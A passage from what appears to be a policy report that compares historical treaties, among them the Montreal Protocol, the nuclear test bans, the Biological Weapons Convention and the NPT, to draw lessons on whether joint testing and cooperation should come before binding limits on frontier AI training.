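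Still, the return to democracy may explain both the visits and the limit. In a statement published by the Brazilian government, both countries' foreign ministers give it much of the credit. Pereira (2017) divides the cooperation into three periods, which support a more mixed account. Military officers led the search for dialogue between 1979 and 1982, despite mutual distrust. Civilians took a growing part from 1983, while Brazil still ran a secret parallel programme, but they came to dominate and turned the cooperation into permanent institutions only after 1988. Dialogue began before democracy, but the binding limit came only once civilians were in control. In September 1990 President Fernando Collor publicly closed a shaft in the Amazon that the Brazilian military had dug for a nuclear test.

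Other countries accepted similar limits without such visits. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Chile put Latin America's treaty against nuclear weapons fully into force in 1994. Shared work was one way to reach the limit, and it may have been the only one open to two rivals who distrusted outside inspectors. Neither rival, however, had a finished weapon to give up or feared losing a decisive lead through a few months' delay.

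### Two decades of seismology before a test ban

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground tests, partly because Washington and Moscow couldn't agree on how many inspections they would need to tell small explosions from earthquakes. In March 1976 Sweden submitted papers on a cooperative network of seismic stations, according to Console in *The GSE Story*. That year the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) to make a future test ban easier to check. Its members exchanged seismic recordings, tried out ways of sending them between countries, and wrote a preliminary operations manual for international data centres.

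The group also ran global trials. *GSETT 3* (1994) describes plans for the third trial, which was meant to test a new monitoring system under realistic operating conditions. The trial began full operation in January 1995, a year after governments started negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A document published by the Acronym Institute shows that the negotiators' mandate required them to take the group's work into account.

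In no other arms control case is it clearer that shared work shaped the text of a limit. The treaty's monitoring system checks for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles. Ringdal (1996) considered seismic monitoring the most advanced of these methods, largely because of the group's work. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary for all 20 years of its existence, then spent almost 20 more helping to prepare the treaty's verification system.

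The group had no such influence on when governments would negotiate. It worked for almost 18 years before treaty talks began. They began because the Cold War had ended, and the Soviet Union had suspended its tests in 1991 and the United States in 1992. The experts supplied a way to check the ban, but the talks depended on governments wanting one.

Dozens of countries that had never sent an expert to the group signed the treaty in 1996, but most of them had never planned to test a bomb. Deep involvement in the science did not guarantee acceptance either. The United States hosted the group's experimental data centre near Washington, yet its Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. The treaty needs ratification by 44 named states and has still not entered into force. NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* describes the commission that builds the treaty's monitoring network and prepares for a first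 meeting of the parties.

Seismologists could take their time under Sweden's approach because improving instruments and computers made a test ban easier to check each year. A compute threshold may instead become harder to check as algorithms improve. If an AI expert group took 20 years to prepare its methods, there might no longer be a checkable limit to apply them to.

### From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

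In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Three years later governments adopted a plan for joint research and monitoring, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Ozone Timeline*. When they turned to limits, some wanted to ban CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community offered a 30% cut. Governments settled for the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which set no limits on CFCs. They also passed a resolution calling for workshops on how to control CFCs (Central College, *Ozone Diplomacy*, 2019).

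UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986) covers a meeting of experts from 26 countries in Leesburg, Virginia, that September. Richard Benedick, the American diplomat who chaired it, told them they were there to exchange views, not to negotiate. They compared caps on the production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals, bans on particular products, and taxes. One paper divided any control strategy into six choices, including which chemicals to cover, how strict to be and when to start. Another compared the costs of acting now or later and found that waiting made sense if ozone depletion was unlikely, but not if it was likely. A third found that neither production caps nor limits on spray cans and foams, as modelled, would adequately slow the build-up of chlorine.

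Officials attached this report to the background papers for the protocol talks, which opened in December 1986, and Benedick later led the American delegation. Spector (1992), in *International Environmental Negotiation*, describes an international community of researchers that worked closely with officials and offset the influence of industry. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which set the first worldwide limits on CFCs.

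Voluntary exchange had weaknesses, however. At Leesburg, a UN official complained that few governments had answered requests for information about their CFCs. The Protocol required each party to report its 1986 production, imports and exports within three months of joining, and to report every year after that. Binding cuts created a need for figures that governments had been slow to share voluntarily.

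There were other causes too. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) uses declassified records to show that President Reagan gave handwritten guidance on the negotiations and that his economic advisers helped win over a divided cabinet. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. Substitutes were not yet ready for many uses, but producers expected to develop them if regulation made the investment worthwhile. Historians and diplomats in GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* say the politics were also unusually favourable, mentioning the thaw in the Cold War and the small number of negotiators. DeSombre calls the case "remarkably particular" in *The experience of the Montreal Protocol*.

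China and India took part in the Leesburg workshop but did not join the Protocol until 1991 and 1992, after its members offered them money. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* notes that few developing countries were among the original signatories. The shared research helped wealthy countries agree on a first limit, but it did not persuade everyone who attended the workshops, and many developing countries that had skipped the early ones joined later.

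Spector's contributors also think that starting the ozone negotiations and reaching the first results 10 or 15 years earlier would have made a great difference. Their judgement counts against the view that the years before the Vienna Convention were useful preparation that could not have been shorter.

### How Montreal's first limit grew

The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988) covered five CFCs and three halons, which are chemicals used in fire extinguishers. It weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, from 0.6 for the mildest CFC to 10 for the worst halon. Governments applied the limits to the weighted total for each group, so they could choose which chemicals to cut first. For example, a country that used 100 tonnes of a CFC with a weight of 1 and 50 tonnes of another with a weight of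 0.8 had a total of 140. To get down to 80%, or 112, it could use 28 fewer tonnes of the first or 35 fewer of the second.

The limit was weak. Wealthy countries had to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level, then cut it by a fifth from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. Developing countries that used little could wait another ten years. The parties had not agreed to give up CFCs completely, but they included or soon added three mechanisms that made the Protocol much stricter.

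The Montreal Protocol required panels of experts to review the science, technology and economics at least every four years, starting in 1990. The parties could then change the size and timing of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. They had to try for consensus, but if that failed, two-thirds of those voting could decide, provided they accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The new limits took effect six months after official notification, without ratification by national parliaments, and bound even the countries that had voted against them. A government couldn't join with reservations, and it had to wait four years before it could give a year's notice to leave.

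The parties used this power twice within five years. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London* (1990) and the Global Atmosphere Division's *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol* (1993) give the new dates.

| Meeting | CFC consumption allowed in wealthy countries, as a share of the 1986 level |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from mid-1989, 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 100% until the end of 1994, 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
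| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

In London the parties to the Montreal Protocol dropped the first small cut, due in 1993, in exchange for much deeper cuts later. In Copenhagen they moved the phase-out date forward by four years. They adopted the Copenhagen adjustments in November 1992, and these bound every party from September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* shows that the parties used the same procedure for a small correction in 1995, when they changed one percentage in the limit on one group of substitutes from 3.1 to 2.8.

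Adding new chemicals takes longer, because an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties adopted four amendments between 1990 and 1999 but did not finish ratifying them until 2014. A similar division for AI would let governments lower an agreed compute threshold by vote but require fresh consent to regulate new areas, such as research into algorithms.

Majority voting was acceptable partly because certain groups of countries could block a decision. Under the 1987 rules, countries that used more than half of the chemicals could stop any adjustment. In London the parties replaced this rule with a requirement for separate majorities among developing and wealthier countries. If 40 developing and 20 wealthier countries vote, an adjustment needs 40 of the 60 votes, including at least 21 from developing countries and 11 from wealthier ones.

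**Trade measures.** Within a year of the Protocol's start, parties had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from countries outside it. They also had to list products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those products from outsiders unless they had objected to the list. They agreed to consider a ban on products made with the chemicals, even if none remained in them. The parties were also to discourage exports of CFC technology to outsiders and give no new subsidies for such exports. An outsider could escape the trade bans only if the parties found that it was keeping the limits anyway and had supplied the data to prove it.

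These rules removed two reasons for staying out. A company couldn't avoid the limits by moving its factory abroad and selling back to its old customers, and a country couldn't profit by supplying the markets that others had left. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer places to trade. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* added a ban, starting in 1993, on exporting CFCs to outsiders. It also treated a party that refused the limits on a newly controlled chemical as an outsider for trade in that chemical, so countries had a reason to accept each amendment as well as the original Protocol.

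**A fund for developing countries.** The London Amendment created a Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra cost of complying. Trade penalties alone might have looked like an attempt by wealthy countries to make poorer ones pay for a problem that the poorer ones had not caused. For example, if a refrigerator factory costs $10 million to build with CFC equipment and $12 million with a substitute, the fund covers the $2 million difference. Wealthier countries contribute according to the scale they use for UN contributions. The two groups share control of the executive committee, and if there is no consensus, spending decisions need a majority of each group.

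The fund also gave poorer countries a form of insurance. The parties accepted that these countries' ability to comply would depend on the money and technology they received. If a developing country had done all it could and still fell short because support was inadequate, it could notify the secretariat. The other parties could not then start non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to consider its case.

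The interim fund opened in 1991. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries and completed 86% of them, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* reports that the fund's largest round of contributions was just under $1 billion. In July 2026 delegates discussed how much the fund would need for 2027 to 2029, ahead of a meeting of the parties in November, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026).

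The parties to the Montreal Protocol had phased out CFCs worldwide by 2010, apart from small exemptions, and every UN member has joined. Most of this progress came after the first binding limit. The limit gave industry a reason to develop substitutes, and cheaper substitutes made the next cut easier to accept. The ozone case is therefore at least as good an argument for a weak first limit that governments can tighten as for a long period of cooperation without one. Governments would need another source of momentum for limits on frontier training, because a company that gives up a large training run has no obvious substitute.

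### The climate convention, Kyoto and Paris

Diplomats tried to repeat the ozone success with greenhouse gases. In the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, countries agreed to report their emissions, support research and meet regularly. Wealthier countries also aimed to bring emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. This aim was not binding, the convention had no means of enforcing it, and compliance was low, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Geography/Environmental Studies 339*.

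The Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted in 1997, also built on earlier preparatory work. Its negotiators used the convention's meetings, secretariat and emissions reports, and kept 1990 as the main base year. Wealthier countries accepted binding targets that would reduce their combined emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels over the period 2008 to 2012, but China and India accepted no binding targets.

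The United States had ratified the convention and taken part in five years of meetings. A few months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from limits. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. President George W. Bush cited economic harm and the Senate's vote when he rejected it. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2019) compares this refusal with the Senate's unanimous approval of the Montreal Protocol nine years before the 95–0 vote. American leaders had expected the benefits of protecting the ozone layer to far exceed the costs, but they didn't expect the same of Kyoto.

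The Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005 only because Russia ratified it. Russia's emissions had collapsed with the Soviet economy, so its target required no cuts, and the European Union had offered to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Canada accepted a target that did require cuts, missed it and withdrew.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that stricter targets would not fix the Kyoto Protocol because a treaty also had to make countries join and comply. Trade restrictions might do this, as they had under the Montreal Protocol, but restrictions strong enough to work might be neither credible nor legitimate. Almost everything a modern economy sells involves carbon emissions, whereas CFCs were used in only a few products. Barrett recommended separate, linked agreements on individual gases.

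The 2015 Paris Agreement set up cooperation on climate change without binding limits on emissions. Each country sets its own target and must report on its progress, but has no legal duty to reach the target. Nearly every country joined on these terms. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021, and began to leave again in January 2025. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett said that Paris, like earlier climate pacts, does not assure countries that others will do their share.

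The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, produced the most successful binding limit on a greenhouse gas that the largest emitters helped to negotiate. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, its parties agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and strongly warm the climate, by more than 80% over 30 years. They already had a fund, trade rules and an industry used to changing chemicals. The amendment was close to Barrett's earlier proposal to treat gases separately.

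Almost every country joined the climate convention, so nobody can compare its members with states that stayed out. But the case shows that decades of joint research, reporting and meetings are not enough when a limit is expensive and outsiders can benefit from others' restraint. A limit on frontier training could also be expensive for the countries leading in AI, and several years of successful joint testing would not by itself lower that cost.

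### The six cases compared

| Case | Time from cooperation to signing the limit | Did negotiators reuse the earlier work? | Was there another cause? | Did states that skipped the earlier work accept the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, then Partial Test Ban Treaty | 46 days | No sign of it | Yes: the Cuban missile crisis and talks since 1958 | Yes, including Britain |
| Helsinki and Stockholm, then limits on European forces | 15 years from Helsinki, 4 from Stockholm | Yes: definitions and the principle of inspection | Yes: Gorbachev | No comparison: all signatories had taken part |
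| Nuclear visits, then the Argentine–Brazilian agency | 4 years from the first presidential visit, 11 from the 1980 agreement | Yes: people and accounting methods | Partly: elected governments, though dialogue began under military rule | Yes, for similar limits: Chile and South Africa |
| Seismic expert group, then Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 20 years | Yes: people, methods and a tested network | Yes: the end of the Cold War | Many signed, but the treaty is not in force |
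| Vienna Convention, then Montreal Protocol | 2½ years | Yes: people, research and policy options | Yes: the ozone hole, American support and expected substitutes | Yes, mostly after the fund began |
| Climate convention, then Kyoto and Paris | 5 years to Kyoto, 23 to Paris | Yes: meetings, emissions reports and the base year | Partly: Russia's ratification put Kyoto into force | No comparison: almost every state had joined the convention |

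## Past cases where limits came first or in the same bargain

Governments have also negotiated limits with little prior cooperation, and have exchanged restraint for technical help in a single treaty. Earlier cooperation was possible in some of the five cases below, but it would clearly have helped in only one, a limit on nuclear tests where the two sides could not agree on how to measure the tests.

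### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to a new United Nations commission that an international authority should control uranium mining and the production of bomb material, and inspect other atomic work. Control would take effect in stages, according to his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

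Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. An American diplomatic telegram from Smith (1946) quotes the Soviet plan as calling for a ban on making and using atomic weapons and the destruction of existing stocks. According to EBSCO, Moscow wanted the bombs destroyed before any system of control took effect, and refused to let an international body control plants on Soviet territory.

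Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. The Soviet Union would open its mines and laboratories under Baruch's plan while the United States still had its bombs. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy those bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Washington was unwilling to give up the bomb without adequate controls because it was also sending its wartime army home and believed that Soviet troops threatened eastern Europe.

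The commission approved the main American principles on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946). But the plan could not work without Soviet consent, and it had failed by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

There was an earlier chance for some cooperation in 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Moscow about the bomb before using it. They refused. Openness might have reduced Soviet suspicion, but it would have told Stalin little, because he already had spies inside the American project. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, the Digital Archive's collection of Soviet documents, says in its introduction that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. If Stalin wanted a bomb regardless of what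 the Americans did, sharing research would mainly have helped him get one sooner.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. In February 1922, after three months of talks in Washington, they signed a treaty with France and Italy limiting all five fleets. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) records that they exchanged ratifications in August 1923. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. These totals were below what most of the five already had, and the countries scrapped large numbers of ships, according to the U.S. Navy.

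The treaty relied on governments to report their own shipbuilding and provided for no inspectors. It could work without them because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign diplomats could watch. A government that saw a rival start building an extra ship had time to start one too.

Japan accepted the smaller share as part of a wider bargain. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes three agreements that the conference reached together to reduce tension in Asia and the Pacific. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a limit would also shrink the American fleet, which threatened Japan more than any other. The naval treaty stopped the United States and Britain from adding fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. American negotiators also knew the lowest share that Tokyo would accept because their codebreakers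 were reading Japan's telegrams, according to the encyclopaedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*.

The Washington Naval Treaty shifted competition to ships whose numbers it did not limit. It capped cruisers at 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, and navies then raced to build cruisers up to those limits. A cap on initial training runs could similarly push AI developers towards post-training and better algorithms.

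In 1930 the five powers agreed not to build replacement battleships until the end of 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The politicians who had accepted the limits were already losing power in Tokyo. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and at the end of 1934 it gave the required two years' notice to end the Washington Naval Treaty. Time reported that the treaty would end on 31 December 1936. France was already violating it, and less than three weeks before it expired the French government increased the violation by another 35,000 tons, according to *Washington Naval Treaty*.

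Earlier cooperation would probably have changed little. Britain and Japan had been formal allies since 1902, all five powers had fought on the same side in the war, and each could already check the others' battleships. The treaty ended because Japan's aims had changed since 1922, and no exchange of information could have prevented that. Three powers signed a successor treaty in 1936 and agreed to exchange information on their shipbuilding, according to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, but Japan was not among them.

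### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, and it had no inspectors. The United States had announced in 1969 that it would give up its own biological weapons, which its military did not value highly, so it saw little need to check that other states did the same.

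The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines, to develop weapons alongside the military's laboratories. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. In *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*, Tucker argues that the treaty failed to prevent such systematic violations because it had no means of enforcement.

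In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, and they added more subjects in 1991. Nobody checked these confidence-building measures, and the Soviet Union filed reports while its secret programme continued. In terms of Kydd's model, an untrustworthy state could send the signal as easily as a trustworthy one.

Experts then studied how to verify the ban, and from 1995 governments negotiated a protocol with declarations and visits. In early 2001 SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, found few signs that the most determined states would compromise. Iran and several other countries, for example, objected to the export controls that some members still ran among themselves. In July the United States rejected the draft. Its ambassador, quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025), argued that methods that worked for other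 weapons would not work for biological ones. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Washington also feared the protocol would expose secrets of its biodefence programme and drug companies. Most other governments thought the protocol could protect such secrets and still give them more confidence in each other.

Biological weapons work is hard to identify by inspection because the equipment also has ordinary uses. NTI notes that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons. Unlike a battleship yard, which has one obvious product, a fermentation plant or data centre can serve a permitted or prohibited purpose.

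The two rivals did cooperate on disease before the ban. From the late 1960s, American and Soviet doctors worked together in the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and the Soviet Union donated huge amounts of vaccine. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later described how the Soviet military had meanwhile produced smallpox as a weapon. The campaign saved millions of lives, but it gave American officials no warning about the weapons programme.

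Cooperation went further in the 1990s, when Western governments paid to secure and convert former Soviet laboratories. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The norm against biological weapons* reports that Russia welcomed the help at Biopreparat sites, but that its defence ministry refused visits to military sites and blocked joint research grants to scientists there. Inspection rights in the 1972 treaty might have exposed the Soviet programme. But Moscow then opposed foreign inspectors, so insisting on inspections would more likely have resulted in no treaty.

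### A limit on nuclear tests without the data to check it

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the closest precedent for joint AI testing, because it depended on measuring something each side produced at its own secret sites. It prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

Negotiators wrote the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in five weeks. Edward Ifft, the deputy American negotiator, describes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* how scientists from both sides argued their points at a blackboard in Moscow. Leaders wanted something to sign at a summit, and Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty on 3 July 1974. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) trace how the threshold, the largest test the treaty would allow, rose. The American arms control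 agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150. They think the United States chose the higher number mainly because it would disrupt American weapons development less.

The limit took effect only in 1976, and both sides used the delay to test large weapons. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet and 13 American tests above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976. An AI agreement that announced a compute threshold two years ahead would give developers a similar reason to exceed it before it took effect.

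The delay gave negotiators time to deal with nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as digging canals. Nobody could tell from an explosion what its makers intended, so a second treaty, signed in 1976, counted any explosion inside a declared weapons test site as a weapons test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful. Each peaceful explosion also had to stay within 150 kilotons, so a government could not test a larger weapon by calling the test peaceful.

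To check the limit, each country would record the other's explosions on seismometers thousands of kilometres away and calculate the yield from the size of the waves. The calculation depends on the rock beneath the test site. Magnitude rises with the logarithm of yield, so a fixed error in magnitude multiplies the estimated yield by a fixed factor. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and weakens seismic waves, while the older, colder rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries them well. An explosion of a given yield therefore looked larger in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. American seismologists already knew of the problem. When they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, it gave 300 kilotons.

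*Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) gives a formula for estimating yield from seismic magnitude in the part of Kazakhstan where the largest tests took place. It estimates that explosions there measured about 0.35 magnitude units higher than explosions of equal yield in Nevada. By that formula, an analyst who ignored the difference would estimate a legal 100-kiloton test at nearly 280 kilotons. Correcting for half the difference would still give about 167 kilotons, an apparent violation.

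American analysts corrected for only about half. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Air Force's scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed adjusting, but recommended a cautious figure to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990, the American government repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

As a remedy, the treaty required each government to give the other the yields of two earlier tests in each distinct part of its test site, along with details of the rock, so that analysts could match the waves they had recorded to known explosions. But the exchange would happen only when both countries ratified the treaty, and the United States did not. From 1976 both sides said they were keeping to a limit that neither could check properly. Critics then cited the lack of good measurements as a reason not to ratify, which blocked the exchange of data that could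 have improved them.

### An argument about error

Seismic estimates also varied at random, even after analysts corrected for the rock. The American government described the error as a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

Defence officials told Congress that the Soviet Union could test at 300 kilotons and appear to comply. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had only one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of being measured at 600 or more. A government that wanted to cheat could not choose which way the error would go. Analysts could also have reduced the error by combining types of seismic wave whose errors are independent. Two methods that are each accurate to a factor of two are together accurate to a factor of about 1.6, and three to about 1.5.

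The negotiators had also expected accidental breaches, since designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly. They agreed in writing that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would lead to consultations but not count as violations.

Contemporaries drew opposite lessons from the dispute. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) argued that it showed the danger of signing an agreement before securing strict verification. Evernden and Marsh's *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) argued that the charges of cheating were wrong and came from a failure to allow for the difference in geology. British seismologists had long estimated lower yields than the Americans, and Ifft writes that experts finally accepted the British estimates as more accurate.

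### The joint experiment of 1988

President Reagan wanted to replace distant seismometers with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how quickly the cable shortens. Engineers then calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. The Soviet government had resisted the method, partly because it brought foreigners so close to the bomb, but agreed in December 1987 to try it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

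By the following summer the two sides had exchanged data, each on five of its own past explosions. Moscow had never provided such data before (Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets End Test-Verification Talks; Broad Progress Cited*). On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The two governments had agreed that both bombs should yield between 100 and 150 kilotons.

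Neither government published its measurements, but some appeared in the press. Van der Vink and Paine collected the figures for Nevada, and Sykes collected those for Kazakhstan.

| Explosion | Method | Reported yield |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, August 1988 | American CORRTEX, two cables | 155 and 163 kilotons |
| Nevada, August 1988 | Soviet seismometers far away | 140 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk, September 1988 | American measurement on site | 115 kilotons |
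| Semipalatinsk, September 1988 | Soviet measurement on site | 122 kilotons |

In Nevada, CORRTEX, the method Washington preferred, measured the American test at 163 kilotons, which was over the treaty limit, while the method Washington had called inadequate showed no violation. The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty, and it was probably right. CORRTEX was accurate only to a factor of about 1.3, so an explosion of 140 kilotons could easily be measured as 163. An error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable would change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. But American officials were now making the same allowance for error that they had refused to make for Soviet tests.

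The explosion in Kazakhstan was the first Soviet test whose yield foreigners had measured on site. Sykes and a colleague found that the reported yields agreed with the formula they had already worked out from seismic waves, so the larger correction for the rock was about right. Sykes applied improved versions of it to tests up to mid-1988 and found only five that averaged above 150 kilotons. The highest was 170, and all five were close enough to the limit to be consistent with compliance. His figures could not rule out breaches of about 10%, and Ifft says it is still unknown whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit.

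### What the experiment settled

The experiment gave both governments a method they could write into a treaty. A White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988) said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and unintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now be able to accept its routine use. By February 1990 the American government had stopped asserting that violations were likely, and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. Under the new verification protocol of 1990, each country had to announce every test. The other could measure any explosion above 50 kilotons with CORRTEX, inspect the site of any above 35, and collect readings from three seismic stations on the tester's territory. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed.

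The scientists who took part thought they had gained personal ties as well as a method. In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the leader of the Soviet technical team in Nevada calls personal contact with American physicists the experiment's main result. The two countries' weapons laboratories went on to work together on other problems in the 1990s. The scientists' accounts, though, are fond memories of a project they helped make succeed.

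The experiment may not have been technically necessary. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would be little better than seismometers if the Soviet Union supplied calibration data. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban deliberately prolonged the dispute. CORRTEX needs a hole beside a bomb whose test has been announced, so it cannot detect secret tests and would have been no use for checking a complete ban. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some colleagues saw this as an advantage because time spent on such methods would delay stricter limits. Moscow had offered to stop testing altogether. The White House complained that seismologists lacked Soviet data, yet in 1987 it rejected a plan by members of Congress for 12 American-run seismic stations on Soviet territory.

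Van der Vink and Paine are not neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that had installed its own seismometers around the Soviet test site in 1986 and campaigned for a complete ban. Ifft, who served under both parties, views the treaty more favorably and thinks it was probably the best approach for its time. But even he attributes the delay in the data exchange to politics rather than science.

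Earlier cooperation would have helped here. Both governments accepted the data exchange in 1974, and if they had exchanged the data at signing, the charges of cheating would have had much less support. More intrusive measures were probably not possible then. Ifft notes that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had resisted on-site inspections so firmly that Kennedy settled for a partial test ban in 1963. Moscow became much more open to inspection under Gorbachev, who also wanted American agreement to cuts in missiles and armies.

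A joint test of an AI model could help states check compliance with a capability limit, as the explosion in Kazakhstan did for the threshold. A model's score depends on the prompts, software tools and computing time that testers give it, just as a seismic reading depends on the rock. If American and Chinese institutes tested the same model and got different scores, they could work out the cause before either country accused the other of breaking a limit. The 1974 treaty suggests that the two countries should exchange such results as soon as they sign an agreement, without waiting for ratification.

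The parallel has two weaknesses. An explosion has a fixed yield that instruments can estimate, while a model may perform far better next year when someone finds a new way to use it. Joint testing, like CORRTEX, also covers only what the owner declares. The protocol was little used before testing stopped. Soviet teams monitored two more American explosions, and American teams monitored none because the Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990.

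### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Atoms for Peace

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 combined a limit with technical help. States without nuclear weapons promised not to make or acquire them and agreed to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to civil nuclear technology, and states that had it promised to share it. Ifft notes that the treaty also promised them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

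Cooperation had begun 15 years before. In his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that governments give nuclear material to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity. The United States then published technical papers, trained foreign scientists and supplied research reactors to dozens of countries. The Soviet Union started a similar programme for its allies. The IAEA opened in 1957.

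The treaty's negotiators relied on Atoms for Peace, which gave them more to trade. They already had an inspection agency with staff and methods, and they could offer technology that many governments used and wanted more of.

Early help with civilian nuclear technology came with weak conditions. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both in return for a promise of peaceful use. The reactor was not under international inspection. India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, used the reactor's plutonium in a device that it exploded in May 1974 and described as peaceful. Supplier countries responded by agreeing on common rules for nuclear exports, and from 1992 they normally required inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear activities for major sales.

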